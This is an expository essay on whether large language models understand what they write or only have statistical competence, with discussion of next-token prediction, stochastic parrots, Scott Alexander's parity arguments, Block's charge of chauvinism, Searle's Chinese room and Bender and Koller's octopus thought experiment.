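# Whether abstract understanding and statistical competence remain distinct at large scale

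## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the first widely known large language model, in 2020. Since then, such models have come to hold conversations, write computer programs and solve olympiad mathematics, and much of this progress came from making them bigger and training them on more text. Most AI researchers used to agree that machines did these things badly because they did not understand anything, but researchers are now divided. Some think the models understand a good deal of what they write about. Others think the models have learned which words go together, on a scale nobody has good intuitions about, and that this is still different from understanding. Still others say that at this size the distinction between understanding and statistics no longer means anything, and that people who insist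 on it are only defending a human privilege.

### Predicting the next word

Given the words "To be or not to", a trained model will probably rate "be" as the likeliest continuation. The example comes from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, and the whole training task consists of cases like it. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models*, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each position in a text the network computes

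$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of every possible token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the right token gets slightly more probability next time. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer sequence.

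Prediction of this kind is much older than neural networks. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows each short run of words (usually five or fewer) in a large body of text, and uses those counts to predict the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are". A model that counts what follows pairs of words has only "the cabinet" to go on, and since "is" follows "the cabinet" more often than "are" does, it gets the verb wrong. A window of five words would include "keys", but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of five, and almost none of them appear in any library. When a run has no recorded count, the model has to fall back on shorter runs, which can leave out "keys". Noam Chomsky made a famous objection of this sort in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse were equally unlike anything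 previously said or written, so a statistical model could rate them as equally bad English, though any speaker hears that only the first is grammatical.

A neural network has a fixed number of weights instead of such a table, and its training text can run to trillions of words. Networks do store some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence of a limit on how much networks can memorise. For the rest, the network has to compress, because training favours weights that serve many passages at once. "Find the subject and match the verb to it" would be an excellent compression of English verb agreement. "Match the verb to the nearest noun" is a simpler compression that is right most of the time. The two rules give different answers on sentences like the one about the keys, and on a wide range of such sentences modern models' predictions follow the grammatical structure.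 But the need to compress does not by itself determine which regularity a network will learn.

Scale means three things that usually grow together: the number of weights (also called parameters), the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, two years later, had 540 billion. Deep networks had already overtaken n-gram models in tasks such as translation by about 2015, according to Keller and Eisenmann. Later, networks trained only to predict text could, surprisingly, do many tasks they had not been specifically trained for.

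The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" needs two qualifications. The models people talk to have also been trained on example answers and on human ratings of their answers, so prediction is not the only thing that shaped them. And a training objective is not a description of what the trained system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for confusing the two. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction and has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective therefore doesn't rule out understanding, but this is no argument that models do understand, since a simple objective can also produce a simple trick.

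### What people have meant by understanding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls the concept "protean", and philosophers have defined it in several ways. One view, which Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces back at least to Aristotle, is that a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause.

Other philosophers say that someone who understands a subject grasps how its elements fit together. Grimm (2005) complained in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that they usually don't explain what this "grasping" is. The philosopher James Woodward gave a more definite account, in which grasping how a system fits together means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?", and so anticipate which changes in one part will alter another. This makes understanding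 testable and allows for degrees of it.

Another standard is unification, which means bringing many facts under few rules. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate it with the planets: Ptolemy's circles upon circles gave way to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's short causal account based on gravity. A system can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but thinks they generally fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding unifies only weakly.

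What these accounts have in common is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which its owner can use in new cases. "Understanding" has that sense from here on. It leaves open whether the grasp consists in something inside the system or in what the system can do, and a good part of the quarrel over language models comes down to this. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, make the issue concrete with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a list of measured times and distances. EQUATION computes

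$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance and the measurements do not, so on a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%. A scientist for whom performance on the test is understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A scientist who takes performance as indirect evidence of what is inside will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

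They can get past the deadlock by testing a case outside the list. If the list has entries for two seconds and three seconds, someone can ask about two and a half. EQUATION returns about 31 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. So even a person who cares only about behaviour has a reason to rank EQUATION higher, provided that the behaviour includes answers to cases outside the list. Performance on cases that were not in the training data is called generalisation, and most of the experimental work on the question concerns it. Generalisation is hard to test in a large language model because nobody has the training data to hand, and it may be most of the internet.

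### Understanding without experience

Part of the disagreement is about whether understanding requires subjective experience. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot called Z. Its code and weights are open to inspection, it only performs mathematical operations on its input, and it excels on every test that anyone has devised or ever will, apparently without having any experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky think that people who disagree about whether Z understands are using different definitions. A system has functional understanding of a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. It has conscious understanding if it also has subjective experience. In their view, the second definition underlies several classic objections to machine understanding, including John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following a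 rulebook.

"Understanding", as defined above, does not include consciousness. Whether Z feels anything is a serious question, but no test of verb agreement or arithmetic will answer it. Someone who is sure that Z feels nothing can still want to know whether it understands how falling objects behave.

Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider a reader who refuses to answer until told how Z works, because Z might rely on accidental correlations or an enormous stored list. They reply that Z could do neither. Accidental correlations fail somewhere, and Z never fails. A finite list could not cover the unlimited supply of meaningful sentences. This is a fair defence of Z, which passes every possible test by stipulation. The argument is much weaker for an actual model, which has passed only a finite number of tests. A model might do very well on those using a list or accidental correlations, and the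 definition of functional understanding, applied to a fixed test, would count it as understanding.

### The parrot and the divided field

The best-known statement of the sceptical view is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the risks of building ever larger models. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

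Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model's text cannot rest on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader. Languages pair forms with meanings, they reasoned, but the training data contain only the forms. People who talk to one another have intentions, share common ground and keep track of what the other person has in mind, whereas nothing in a model's training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, the text seems coherent because readers supply the coherence, building a partial picture of whoever wrote the words even when nobody did. They attributed good scores on tests of language understanding to spurious cues, citing studies that had exposed these cues by carefully changing the test data.

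The question involves two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that text alone cannot supply meaning. The second is that a language model recombines sequences it has observed and has no model of the world. Experiments can test the second claim directly by looking for a world model inside the network. They bear less on the first, which depends on what one thinks meaning is. Models demonstrably write text that is not in their training data, but this does not refute the second claim, because recombining old sequences also produces new sentences.

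Researchers were almost evenly divided when Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate in early 2023. They cited a 2022 poll that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. One camp had the slogan "Scale is all you need" and accused its opponents of "AI denialism". The other thought people were falling for the Eliza effect again. This is the tendency to credit a machine with a mind because of a little humanlike talk, and it is named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

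Mitchell and Krakauer used one example to show why test scores had not settled the matter. In a test of argument comprehension, BERT, an early language model from Google, was given the argument that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then had to choose which of two statements was consistent with the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. BERT did almost as well as people on the test. Then a research group noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. BERT had been using a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers only as long as it matches the rule being tested.

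The models in that survey are long out of date, and so is its conclusion that the systems of the time lacked robust abstraction and causal reasoning apart from "limited sparks". But Millière and Buckner, writing in 2026, still find the disputes "starkly polarized", with no consensus on how to settle them.

### Three ways for a distinction to lose its meaning

Someone who says that the distinction becomes meaningless at large scale may be making any of three claims.

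- *No difference of kind.* There never were two things here. Human understanding is itself a mass of learned regularities, well compressed, and large models have merely made this hard to ignore.
- *Performance requires understanding.* The two things differ, but beyond a certain level of performance only one of them is left, because no list and no set of shortcuts could get a system that far.
- *No practical difference.* The two may still differ inside a large model, but nothing that anyone does with the model depends on which it has.

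The claim that there is no difference of kind applies to people as much as machines, and the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meaningful" argues along similar lines. Defenders of the claim must account for LOOK-UP and EQUATION, which seem to differ in kind. They might answer that a formula is a very short list with very wide coverage, and that every case in between exists. A model's high score alone does not help test this answer, but researchers can study small networks trained on a task they fully understand and watch whether the change from storing answers to computing them is gradual or abrupt. They can also give people the same tests as models. If people also make mistakes when a familiar cue conflicts with a rule, such mistakes cannot show that models have only statistics while people have something else.

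The claim that good performance requires understanding is bolder and easier to refute. It corresponds to Mitchell and Krakauer's question of whether these systems create something like humans' concept-based mental models, and whether scaling improves them. Some of the relevant evidence could come from mathematics, before anyone trains a model. An argument might show that the best possible predictor of a text must recover the process that produced it, or that it need not. The rest comes from examining the inside of trained networks. The claim would be refuted by a single system that performed superbly across a wide range of problems using only shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer thought this possible, suggesting that at sufficient scale any test might contain correlations subtle enough to allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. The claim also depends on how good the performance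 must be. If a system must pass every possible test, as Z does, the claim is close to true by definition. If it only has to pass existing tests, the claim is more doubtful, because BERT did well on one of them by using words such as "not" as cues.

The difference between understanding and statistical competence may not matter in practice. Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious", or the solutions "shortcuts", once correlations do everything that understanding would do. The natural evidence is performance on new problems, especially whether failures on altered or unfamiliar cases disappear as models grow. Cases in which knowing how a model reaches its answers helps someone predict where it will fail are also evidence. The answer could depend on the use. Someone who asks only about times on LOOK-UP's list loses nothing by relying on it and,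 on the figures above, gains a little accuracy, but someone who cannot tell in advance which times will come up risks asking about one that is not on the list. Chen and colleagues observe that the limits of AI systems in medicine and law have often come to light only after a consequential failure.

A model's failures need interpreting too. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. Millière and Buckner stress that the two can differ in either direction. A model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, as BERT did, or fail because of something in the test unrelated to the ability being tested.

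## The argument that denying understanding to machines is human chauvinism

People who say that understanding and statistics do not differ in kind often apply the sceptic's complaint about machines to humans. Scott Alexander did this in *Meaningful*, a very short story published on Slate Star Codex in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2.

Two children read an AI's sentence about boys who splash each other with water until they are soaked. One child is impressed that the AI has learned what water is just from reading. It knows that water splashes and that people who get splashed get wet, and the child asks what else there is to understand. The other child answers that the AI knows only relationships between words, such as which letters tend to appear near which others, and has no idea what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

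Two chemists are watching. One says the children don't understand water either, since neither knows that it is made of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom. The second chemist objects that the girl knows what water looks and tastes like. The first replies that she knows only relationships between sensations. She has learned that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feel and a refreshing taste, and she can predict that if someone throws a bucket of the clear, shiny stuff at her, she will soon be miserable. She may even know that it turns dull, hard things patchy red, but she still doesn't know about H₂O or iron oxide. The second chemist then asks at what level chemists themselves understand water, since beneath the chemistry are quantum fields, and perhaps something deeper beneath those.

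Two angels are watching the chemists. One admires them for realising that there are levels they cannot reach. The other says they have only put a placeholder where an idea should be, which is like knowing to shout "Polo!" when somebody shouts "Marco!" without knowing the history of medieval trade with the East. Alexander prints the missing ideas in an angelic script because no human language has words for them. Finally, God, alone, thinks that his cellular automaton (a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules) is producing some pretty patterns today.

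Everyone in the story who denies that someone else understands makes the same complaint, that the other party relates items to one another without connecting them to the real thing. Someone one level up could make the same complaint about anyone except God. In the comments, a reader proposed as a compromise that a computer knows what a word means if it can do something non-linguistic with it, such as picking out the picture that somebody is describing. Alexander replied that he had meant the story to argue against this sort of view. He accepts that words can be correlated with pictures, or sensations with chemistry, but not that this grounds a merely formal system in something else that is the Real Thing. He considers language, sense data and chemistry to be self-consistent forms of knowledge whose structures match in certain ways, and thinks nobody at any level is justified in saying "I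 understand the Real Thing, whereas you're just shuffling symbols around".

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the parity argument goes like this:

1. The sceptic's reason for denying that a language model understands water is that the model has learned only relations among words and never reaches what the words stand for.
2. People have learned only relations too. Theirs hold among sensations, words and theories, and never reach whatever lies beneath.
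3. A reason that rules out understanding in one case rules it out in every case that it fits equally well.
4. People understand water.
5. So the sceptic's reason does not rule out understanding in a language model.

Someone who accepts all this and still says that the model doesn't understand needs another reason. If their only reason is that the model isn't human, that is human chauvinism, which means denying a system a mental capacity because of differences irrelevant to that capacity.

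The demand for consistency is hard to dispute. A sceptic could meet it by denying that people understand water, and one of the angels comes close to doing so, but few sceptics about machines would want to win that way. The argument therefore depends on the premise that people have only relations in the same sense that a model does. For the model, "only" means that it had nothing but text to learn from, while for people it means that even sight, touch and chemistry stop short of ultimate reality. Someone can make the first objection without making the second.

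The conclusion only removes one reason for denying that models understand. It doesn't support the claim that they do, or show that understanding is the same thing as statistical competence.

### Slurry and levels

In other pieces Alexander argued that people and models really are alike. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, also from 2019, describes the brain as a prediction machine. For example, most readers complete "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to ___" before they notice that there was a question. Alexander admitted that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain only predicts, but he thought GPT-2 was doing the same kind of task. He thought its stories resembled dreams because, like a dreaming brain, it predicted without any check from outside. Its continuation of a battle from *The Lord of the Rings* had suitable characters and heroic speeches,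 but it contradicted itself by saying that Gimli had been in the thick of the battle and hadn't taken part in it.

A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and gave back a slurry. In a reply carried by the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander said he had resisted the urge to say the same of the researcher's mother, but thought it would have been true. He then compared increasingly careful plagiarists. A careless one copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell", a more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and an even more careful one rebuilds the whole sentence. The most careful keeps only the concept, which she can put into any words she likes, and people no longer call that plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 wrote battle scenes by distilling many of them into the concept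 of a battle scene and building a new one from it. He thought everyone else does this too, and that "the difference is how finely we blend it".

The scale illustrates abstraction well, but its last step is unlike the others. A plagiarist with a thesaurus and a grammar book can rewrite the sentence without knowing what a cell is. To show that she has the concept, she would have to say something that is not in the original in any wording, such as what would happen to a muscle cell if its mitochondria stopped working, and more careful rewording won't produce that. Alexander may have been right that GPT-2 had gone some of the way, but he assumed that finer blending leads to the concept, and the sceptic disputes that assumption.

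Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a reply to people who call models "just" predictors. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a genome could not specify a person's native language or mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next piece of sense data and adjusting the connections between neurons towards ones that would have predicted it better. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

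Alexander's argument depends on the level below, which contains the results of all this training. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". When she later does a sum, she carries the one. She isn't predicting her teacher or trying to reproduce, although evolution built her brain for reproduction. Alexander thinks that prediction likewise shaped an AI model, but that the model's thoughts are not about predicting tokens and probably involve a model of the world, as a person's do.

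In 2019 Alexander argued for parity between people and models by describing people as blenders of experience, and in 2026 by denying that either is merely a predictor. The later argument is better because it doesn't depend on the two producing similar text or on human thought being pattern matching. It also refutes the inference from how a model was trained to what it cannot do, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. But Alexander says only that models "probably" contain a world model like a person's. His main example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which found a strange and elaborate procedure. A network could have many such procedures for narrow tasks and still have learned mostly shortcuts. Alexander also concedes that the algorithms of people and models will differ, and that some of the differences might be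 important.

### Chauvinism and liberalism

The charge of chauvinism is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this use of the word to the philosopher Ned Block. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block called a theory of mind chauvinist if it withholds mental properties from systems that have them, and liberal if it ascribes mental properties to systems that lack them. For example, a theory that identifies pain with a brain state excludes any creature that feels pain without a brain, while one that identifies pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways includes anything that behaves that way, whatever is happening inside it.

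Block asked his readers to imagine Martians whom humans trade with and whose novels and philosophy journals they read. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species work very differently inside, as if a designer had made the opposite choice at every point. One species might store a great deal where the other computes, or reason from many axioms and few rules where the other uses few axioms and many rules. Block allowed that the Martians might not deserve to be credited with minds on some ways of filling in the details, but he thought that on many others it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they think. This supports the case for machine understanding, and it suggests that relying heavily on memory does not by itself rule out thinking.

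But in the same paper, Block imagined a rich man who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its credits and debits so that they stand in the same causal relations to one another as his own mental states do. If only the pattern of relations matters, the economy now has a mind, but Block took it as given that it doesn't. The example is awkward for anyone who concludes from "Meaningful" that understanding consists only of relations with the right structure.

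He also proposed a principle that fits language models closely. If the only reason to think that something has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to people, then differences in how it processes information are reasons for doubt. Engineers train language models to reproduce what people write, so a successful model would produce humanlike text whether or not it understood anything. But the principle applies only when resemblance is the sole reason to attribute a mind, and Block did not think that a mind had to work like a human one. He did not claim to have a rule for deciding which systems have minds. He doubted that any description of a system's inputs and outputs could avoid both denying minds to systems that have them and granting minds to systems that lack them, though he offered this as a burden-of-proof argument, not a conclusive one. His strongest doubts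 about machines concerned sensations such as pain, and he was readier to grant them memories and beliefs, which are closer to understanding.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the charge to language models and divide it into two biases. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. They illustrate it with work by Hu and Frank on grammar. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence and have it answer 1 or 2, or can skip the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering the question also requires the skill of making explicit judgements about grammar.

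Comparisons between models and people are easy to get wrong. One study found that people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Sometimes a model only needs more computation to reach the correct answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could repeat the same internal step many times before it answered. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

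A defender could explain away any failure this way, so the excuse needs limits. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is independent of the ability being tested, and the most direct way to check is to look inside the model. People already get this allowance. We don't usually conclude that a student who panicked in an exam knows nothing. Researchers who study language models, by contrast, have mostly worried about successes that hide incompetence. Millière and Rathkopf think this asymmetry suggests bias unless someone can justify it.

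Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism. It is the tendency to assume that any substantial difference between a model's method and people's shows that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people. A network might add numbers better than people do, by a procedure that no person uses. They argue that the test should be whether the procedure is general and flexible. By that test, a network that had memorised a giant table of sums would be no more competent at addition than LOOK-UP is at physics. They also consider the objection that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and so the only proper standard. They reply that the search has to start with people, but that this does not make human traits necessary conditions. If the definition of an ability includes its biological implementation, a silicon machine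 lacks that ability automatically, before anyone has tested it.

It is chauvinism to complain that a model adds in an inhuman way, but not to complain that it can't add numbers it hasn't seen before.

### What the argument leaves standing

The parity argument does rule out one bad standard. If understanding water required contact with ultimate reality, nobody would understand water, so this standard can't separate people from machines. But the argument applies equally to an n-gram model, which has also learned only relations among words, and hardly anyone would say that a table of word counts understands cabinets because it predicts "is" after "the cabinet". Systems that consist entirely of relations can still differ in the respect that matters for understanding. LOOK-UP and EQUATION both only relate times to distances, for example, but only EQUATION gives a distance for two and a half seconds.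 Showing that people and models both use statistics therefore doesn't show that they use the same kind.

Several readers of Slate Star Codex made similar points in the comments. VirgilKurkjian called the Real Thing a red herring, since obviously nobody understands it. The commenter argued that children, chemists and angels can answer questions about situations they have never seen and about how the world would differ if its rules changed slightly, and that GPT-2 lacked the kind of knowledge needed to do this. This standard makes no reference to ultimate reality and is very close to Woodward's "What if things had been different?" test.

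Another reader, Galle, defended the special position of the senses by arguing that water directly causes people's sensations of it, while the word "water" has no such direct connection. This is true, but water also affects text indirectly, through the people who saw it and wrote about it. This longer causal chain loses a good deal of information. Asking the model questions about water seems a better way to find out how much than counting the steps in the chain.

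Another argument concerns how many examples a learner needs. A reader called Dedicating Ruckus observed that no human has ever read 45 gigabytes of text, yet people still handled English far better than GPT-2. A person can also pick up an obscure mathematical system from an explanation and fewer than ten examples. Others replied that no human learner is a blank slate, since anyone who opens a mathematics book has already had millions of experiences, including much practice in learning unfamiliar things. Dedicating Ruckus called this fair, but claimed that no computer had general methods for handling new systems or was close to having them. That claim looks too strong now that a few examples in a prompt can bring models up to human level on nested sentences.

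The difference in the amount of training is still large, though it's less clear what follows from it. A slow learner can end up understanding a subject as well as a quick one. But a system that learned thousands of narrow rules instead of one broad rule would need an enormous number of examples, so needing so much data is some evidence, though not very strong, that a system has learned narrow rules.

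Reliability is harder to weigh. One reader asked what it would mean if a model contradicted itself after a thousand paragraphs instead of two, and how anyone knows that people don't do the same. Dedicating Ruckus replied that people do make such mistakes, but that doing a task imperfectly is very different from not attempting it. Counting contradictions won't settle this, because a writer who keeps track of the characters and sometimes slips might make as many mistakes as one who keeps track of nothing but knows how battle scenes usually sound. But they should make different mistakes if someone changes the plot to one that neither has seen before.

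### Comparing people to language models

In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) warns against the comparison itself, using the title word for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model (LLM). Capraro thinks the Eliza effect may now have a reverse counterpart, in which people see that models can speak like humans and infer that humans may think like models. That doesn't follow, because two systems can produce similar sentences by different processes.

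He accepts some comparisons between people and machines, since people also predict, compress information, imitate others and recombine what they have learned. The bias is to inflate these partial similarities into a general account of the human mind that ignores bodies, emotions, upbringing and thought without words. He worries that schools will mistake fluent answers for understanding and that employers will find it natural to replace people whom they see as producers of text. These are hypotheses, as he says, and there is no direct evidence yet of how common the bias is or what effects it has.

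Alexander's comparison with dreams is open to this objection. He concluded that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain" from the dreamlike quality of its stories. But in the same Slate Star Codex post he also suggests that this may be "just what bad prediction machines sound like". If keeping the characters straight is the hardest part of telling a story, two very different machines would both fail at it first, and the resemblance would not be evidence of how either works.

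The essay on levels is less exposed, since it argues from how brains and models learn, not from what they write. Capraro distinguishes LLMorphism from predictive theories of the brain, but he adds that many of those theories give a central place to the body and to action, which bears on Alexander's analogy. A child can push a glass off the table to see what happens. A model learning from a fixed body of text can only read about someone else doing it. Being able to interfere with things is an advantage in learning how they depend on each other, though people also learn a good deal about causes from books.

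The defenders' best reply is to drop the claim that people and models work alike. If different mechanisms can produce similar output, a difference in mechanism doesn't prove a lack of competence. The defenders can then ask the sceptic to name a difference that bears on understanding and to say what a system with that deficiency will be unable to do. Cohn-Gordon makes this demand in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, using Daniel Dennett's term "deepity" for a sentence with one reading that is true but trivial and another that is false but would be earth-shaking if true. His example is the claim that language models are mere stochastic parrots. On the trivial reading, a model produces words as a probabilistic function of earlier words and other data, and so does a person. On the other reading, a model can answer properly only when it has seen the question before. Cohn-Gordon thinks this is obviously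 false of ChatGPT, which succeeded when he asked it to translate "I want to travel the world" into the language of the country whose capital is Madrid, and then to describe two situations in which people might say this with different intentions.

Cohn-Gordon also borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a tourist in Oxford who sees all the departments and then asks where the university is. Cohn-Gordon thinks people make the same mistake when they watch a system behave intelligently and still ask whether it really understands. But the tourist is mistaken only because he has already seen the departments. A few good answers from ChatGPT are much weaker evidence, as BERT's high score on the argument test showed.

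It is still fair to ask sceptics for a prediction, and some have given one. Gary Marcus, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, held that newer models still lacked cognitive models of the world, and performance on new problems can count for or against that. But defenders who ask for an observable difference between understanding and statistical competence have to accept that there might be one. They must then give up the claim that the two were never distinct, though they can still accuse a sceptic who names no difference of chauvinism.

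## Arguments that size and performance are not enough

A sceptic can also refuse to name an observable difference between understanding and statistical competence. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, described a system that answers questions as well as any person would, and argued that it understands nothing. If he was right, good performance alone never establishes understanding, and neither does making a language model bigger if only its performance improves.

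### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people answer that he didn't, and Schank's program could do the same because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle tested this claim by imagining himself following the program's instructions.

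John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" describes a thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules become so good, and he gets so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and does not understand the Chinese ones.

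Searle argues that a bigger rule book would make no difference, because he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. He considers a view close to the modern one about scale, that understanding English is just more of the same symbol manipulation. He admits that he hasn't shown this to be false, though he finds it incredible. He also doesn't think that computers already understand a little and might come to understand more. He says that his own understanding of German is partial, but that the computer's understanding is zero, like his car's.

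The usual answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system is now inside him, but he still understands no Chinese, so nothing in him does. Some defenders say that he then contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

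Searle is right about that last point, but the memorising doesn't prove as much as he thinks. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a kitchen that isn't freezing contains a freezer that is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also complained that the story gets much of its force from the picture of one man shuffling slips of paper. A rule book that could do the job might be as big as the Earth, with robots racing through its pages at nearly the speed of light, and it is less obvious that such a system understands nothing. This is a good reason to distrust one's first reaction to the story, though one's reaction to the larger system is no more reliable.

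Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, criticise sceptics who describe how a language model works and then add the word "just" without justifying it. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. People who call chatbots "just autocomplete" often give no reason for the "just", but Searle does. He argues that in the Chinese room he has everything a program could give a machine, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

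The Chinese room is less useful for distinguishing understanding from statistics than its fame suggests. Suppose the rule book contains LOOK-UP's list of times and distances, with the headings in Chinese. Searle could use it to answer questions without knowing that they were about falling objects, and he could do the same with EQUATION's formula. By his standard neither program understands anything, even though only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. Both lack knowledge of what the symbols refer to, which he thought required a brain or a machine with the same causal powers. Someone who agrees with him can still ask whether a language model is more like LOOK-UP or EQUATION.

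### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about training data. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts sending the answers itself.

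The octopus does well at small talk. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can call the idea cool, because people on the cable have said such things before. She may be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of the few sticks she has. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller predicted that it could not help.

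Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus has only the expressions, which they called form. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. More messages would only give the octopus more form, so size makes no difference in this argument, as in Searle's. But Searle held that no program is sufficient for understanding, however it came about, whereas Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if it had something besides form to learn from.

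This limits how far their argument applies to current chatbots. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, adopts their definition of a language model as a network trained only to predict strings of text. Companies now also train chatbots on human ratings, and many of them on images. Whether ratings or images supply what the octopus lacked is debatable, but a model trained on either has been trained on more than form.

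The main reply to the original argument is that the octopus had too little text to learn from. If the two islanders never discussed bears, it could learn nothing about bears from their messages. But if the cable carried most of the internet, the text would include survival manuals and arguments about whether a sharp stick is any use against a bear. The people who wrote these had dealt with sticks and sometimes with bears, so patterns in their words would partly reflect how sticks and bears behave. Bender and Koller suggested that no system trained purely on text could even complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after a few worked examples in the prompt, so scale mattered a great deal, at least for performance.

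That counts against their prediction more than against their thesis. They can say that the octopus would now give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. But the bear was supposed to expose the missing meaning. If the octopus can talk the islander through the attack, its messages no longer reveal what it lacks, and the argument becomes as hard to test as Searle's. The octopus might still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but it could have some understanding in the sense used here if, for example, it could work out how changing a stick's length or sharpness would affect its use as a weapon.

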